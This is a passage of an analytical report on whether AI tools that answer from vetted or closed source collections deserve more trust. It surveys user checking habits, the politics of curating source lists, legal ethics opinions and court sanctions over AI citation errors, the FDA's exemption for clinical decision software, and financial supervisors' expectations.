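Surveys give a slightly better picture, but they rely on self-reports. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of medical students and resident physicians who used AI reported comparing its output with validated sources most of the time or always. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft records reported checking about 70% of the text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had seen errors checked more. A "vetted" label is meant to increase trust, so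 it could reduce checking, including of the misgrounded answers that vetted sources don't prevent.

Experiments with other kinds of label support the same conclusion. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which showing sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), eye-tracking showed that people spent less time looking at an "AI" label than a "Human" one, and their trust in text labelled "AI" depended more on its content.

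Better presentation of citations may help. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that lets readers expand a citation to see the supporting excerpt, then the evidence that excerpt cites. Participants made better corrections to AI-written claims than people using a chatbot that answers from papers, with about the same effort. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* instead builds source tracing into the software's architecture rather than its display. That seems sensible for high-risk questions, because the check then doesn't depend on a doctor clicking a link.

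None of these studies tested labels that distinguish vetted sources from web pages. Einarsson and colleagues suggest such labels but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how they affect users' trust or checking.

### Who decides the list?

In most products, the developer or the customer's administrator decides which sources to approve. Einarsson and colleagues borrowed their list from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with some help from AI. The list included Wikipedia, "for orientation only", and the Irish branch of the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration. Reviewers working on the same service disagreed with these choices. They objected to Wikipedia in six comments, and one rejected an article because the European Movement had published it.

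The main objection to approved lists is that choosing sources becomes a form of editorial control. Einarsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves and consider such control uncomfortable for a public body because citizens have a claim to open information.

The US government launched its America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 questions and found both correct and incorrect answers. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs. At first the chatbot also contradicted President Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, though it still debunked other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI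 chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change prompted speculation that the administration had interfered, and outsiders can't tell whether someone altered the sources, the instructions or the model.

One reply is that an open search also selects sources, through the search engine's ranking and the model's choices. The Icelandic citations support this. On the deployed service they favoured outlets with right-leaning audiences, while in the April experiment they matched the national population, and nobody intended either result. An accidental bias is less sinister than a deliberate one, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

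Other replies would limit the curator's power. An operator can publish its list of sources with reasons, or an independent body can rate the sources so that the operator doesn't judge the evidence behind its own answers. A tool can also let users choose, as LexisNexis does with its Legal AI and General AI modes, but they must then choose before they know where the answer is. A lawyer who turns on web sources for a client email may also forget to turn them off before asking about a statute.

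The objection is weaker for a hospital or law firm than for a government. Professionals have always relied on publishers and guideline bodies to select material, and they can complain to a colleague about a bad list or look elsewhere, as some will anyway. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee doctor found ChatGPT easier and faster than the AI in Amboss, a curated medical reference. An overly strict list could therefore push users towards tools the hospital doesn't control.

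Professionals also change their minds about which sources to trust, so a list of vetted sources has to be updated. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many US paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are creating their own. If a hundred hospitals had copied the same five-site list, including the CDC, its revised guidance would have reached all their tools at once, and each hospital would have had to notice the change separately.

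## Do professional rules treat closed and open sources differently?

Professional rules mostly do not treat closed and open sources differently. US medical rules come closest, because software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it relies on accepted medical sources. Legal ethics guidance allows lighter checking of some tools built for lawyers, but this depends on the tool's purpose rather than its sources. US financial regulators apply the same supervision and record-keeping rules whatever the source. Using a trusted supplier does not relieve the professional of responsibility in any of the three fields.

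### One sentence from the American Bar Association

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, its guidance on generative AI, in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which the states adapt into their own binding rules. According to the ABA, how much checking a competent lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may need to check less themselves when a tool is made for legal work or for one narrow job, such as brainstorming, particularly if their earlier experience with it gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it.

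The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer reads a smaller set and finds the tool's summaries accurate, they don't have to read every remaining contract in full.

This sentence comes closer than anything else in legal ethics to favoring closed sources, but it depends on whether a tool is designed for lawyers, not on which sources the tool searches. CoCounsel and Lexis+ with Protégé are both designed for lawyers, and both can search the open web. Claude is a general assistant, even when it answers from court opinions in CourtListener. A lawyer who took the sentence literally could check a web-based answer from CoCounsel less carefully than a case-law answer from Claude.

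The allowance also does not cover court filings. In the same opinion, the ABA tells lawyers to review AI output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court, with no exception for legal tools. At most, lighter checking is possible for other work, such as a contract review or a client memo, and the lawyer remains fully responsible for that work too.

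The Mississippi Bar repeated the ABA's sentence word for word in its Opinion No. 267. Critics writing in the National Law Review argue that both bodies are wrong. Their criticism has merit, because Stanford's tests, published before the ABA's opinion, showed that legal research tools designed for lawyers often misstate the law.

### Court rulings since the opinion

Courts have not excused lawyers' errors on the ground that they used a specialist tool. In *Farris*, the 2026 appeal in which a CoCounsel draft misquoted real cases, the judges treated the errors as an ordinary failure to verify. The court tied this to the duty of competence. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* notes that this duty includes keeping up with relevant technology. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) also lists Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers, among the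 issues. That rule mattered because a staff member had run the software.

*Farris* does not contradict the ABA, though. The lawyer had never used CoCounsel for an appeal, so he had little experience to justify trusting it, and he was submitting the work to a court.

Sanctions vary mainly with the harm done. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which a different federal appeals court decided four days earlier. In *Dec*, an immigration case, a few false citations appeared in the section on the standard of review. The judges accepted that these had not affected the outcome and only admonished the lawyer. Neither court required proof of bad faith.

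In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. A special master, appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence, ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. He penalised them for filing unchecked research and did not need to work out which tool had made each mistake.

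Responsibility can also extend to lawyers who never used the tool. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge sanctioned two of them but not the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

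### The US exemption for clinical software

In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information. The statute's examples are peer-reviewed clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines.
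- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software with a medical purpose that fails any of these conditions is a device, and its maker may need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, so the exemption is valuable to companies.

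The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. It describes "well-understood and accepted sources" as those that reflect widely recognised, scientifically supported knowledge, such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Reference material from government agencies and professional organisations can also count.

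The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against, for example, software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. If the same software uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources, it is a device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that this version fails the condition on medical information.

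This rule does reward good sources, but a source can be accepted without being closed.

#### Could a tool that searches the web qualify?

The FDA does not mention web search in the guidance, but a tool that searches the whole web would probably have difficulty qualifying, because its maker cannot show in advance that each page comes from an accepted source. The maker could argue that only the pages used to support a recommendation count and that its software filters out the rest, but it would then have to show that the filter works.

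A tool with an allow-list has a better case, because sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization look much like those the FDA describes. The agency also suggests that software with drug-interaction alerts should link directly to a current source such as DailyMed, a US government website that publishes drug labels.

But a list of approved sites would not be enough to show that a source meets the FDA's description. A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page now questions whether vaccines have been cleared of causing autism. The page does not reflect widely accepted knowledge, so it should fail the FDA's description even though it is on a government site.

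A closed collection can also fall short of the FDA's expectations. OpenEvidence sometimes draws on observational studies from Atropos Health that have not been through journal peer review. For medical information other than published studies and guidelines, the FDA expects similar independent verification, and OpenEvidence would have to show that these studies have had it.

Paywalls may also affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device partly because the doctor cannot get the full study reports. A licensed collection that shows doctors only snippets of articles they can't open is similar. Free web articles have an advantage here because doctors can read them in full.

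The FDA also recommends identifying guidelines by date or version and keeping information up to date, and an old vetted collection may not meet these recommendations. An urgent use such as a stroke alert falls outside the exemption whatever its sources, because the doctor has too little time to review the reasoning.

#### Products outside the exemption

General assistants fit this scheme badly, because whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that two popular models readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. The FDA had not authorised any language model for that purpose at the time.

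In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, the first medical software that uses a language model to talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances, describes UpDoc in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. UpDoc's clinical advice comes from an extremely closed source, so the clearance is little evidence about tools that search for their answers.

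The FDA may later put more weight on test results. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. Innolitics reports that the paper proposes testing the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, not the underlying model alone. A confident answer based on outdated information would count as a safety failure. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes in how a product retrieves documents among the ways such devices evolve after release.

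Under that approach, a tool recommending a cancer drug that had lost its approval would fail whether the old advice came from a licensed guideline or a blog. But the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

### What financial supervisors ask for

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, wrote in a June 2024 notice that its rules are technology neutral and apply whether a firm builds its own AI tool or buys one. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review the results. It warned about hallucinations and about errors from limited, inaccurate or outdated data. It did not tell firms to prefer licensed data to the web.

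The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a similar approach in its examination priorities for 2026. Its examiners planned to check whether firms supervise their use of AI and describe it accurately. They could therefore fault an adviser that tells clients its AI uses only vetted data if the tool also searches the web. The EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

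A closed corpus has a practical advantage in record-keeping, though no rule grants it. If an analyst's note quotes a bond yield that an AI tool found on a free website, the site may later change the figure. A log of the prompt and answer would show what the tool wrote, but the firm would also need a copy of the original page to check whether the tool read it correctly. A licensed data provider may be able to show what its database held that day, if it keeps past versions.

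### Who answers for an error

| | Law | Medicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules require of sources | No particular source, but citations must be accurate | Accepted, verifiable medical sources for the exemption | No particular source, but firms must watch data quality |
| Any reward for a closed corpus | Possibly less checking of legal tools, outside court | None for closure itself, but vetted sources help a product qualify | None |
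| Who answers for an error | The lawyer | The doctor for the treatment, and the maker if the software is a device | The firm, and often the employee |
| What they should be able to show | That they checked the work | The basis for the recommendation | Supervision and records |

A lawyer or firm may still have a contract claim against the supplier, which could recover some money but wouldn't undo a disciplinary finding.

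The medical exemption assumes that a doctor can and will review the basis for a recommendation, but Congress required only that the software make this possible. Doctors may not do it, since in one study their satisfaction with answers was unrelated to the quality of the citations. If they don't, a product can meet every condition of the exemption and still pass on an error that neither the FDA nor the doctor has looked for.

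### Do the error rates justify lighter checking?

Professional rules don't justify lighter checking of what a source says when the source is closed. In Stanford's 2024 tests, the better of the two main legal research tools gave a false or misgrounded answer to about one question in six. If a client memo relies on ten such answers and the errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − (5/6)¹⁰). For a 95% chance that all ten are right, the error rate would have to be about 0.5%.

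The current rate on everyday questions is probably much lower than one in six. But it would have to be more than thirty times lower to reach 0.5%, and nobody has published independent evidence of that.

The ABA's condition about prior experience is harder to meet than it seems. If a tool's true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* checked answers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A lawyer who has checked 20 answers and found no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%. To rule out rates above 0.5%, the lawyer would need to check nearly 600 answers without finding a mistake. The count should start again after a major update, or when the lawyer moves to a different kind of question. Few lawyers will check this many answers, but a large firm or a bar association could do it once and share the results.

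The evidence supports less checking of whether a source exists, at least when the tool links to a document in a closed collection. Reviewers found no invented references among nearly 5,000 that OpenEvidence gave, and the legal publishers' links mostly lead to real documents. But a professional who opens the link to read the cited passage confirms that the source exists anyway, so skipping a separate check saves little work.
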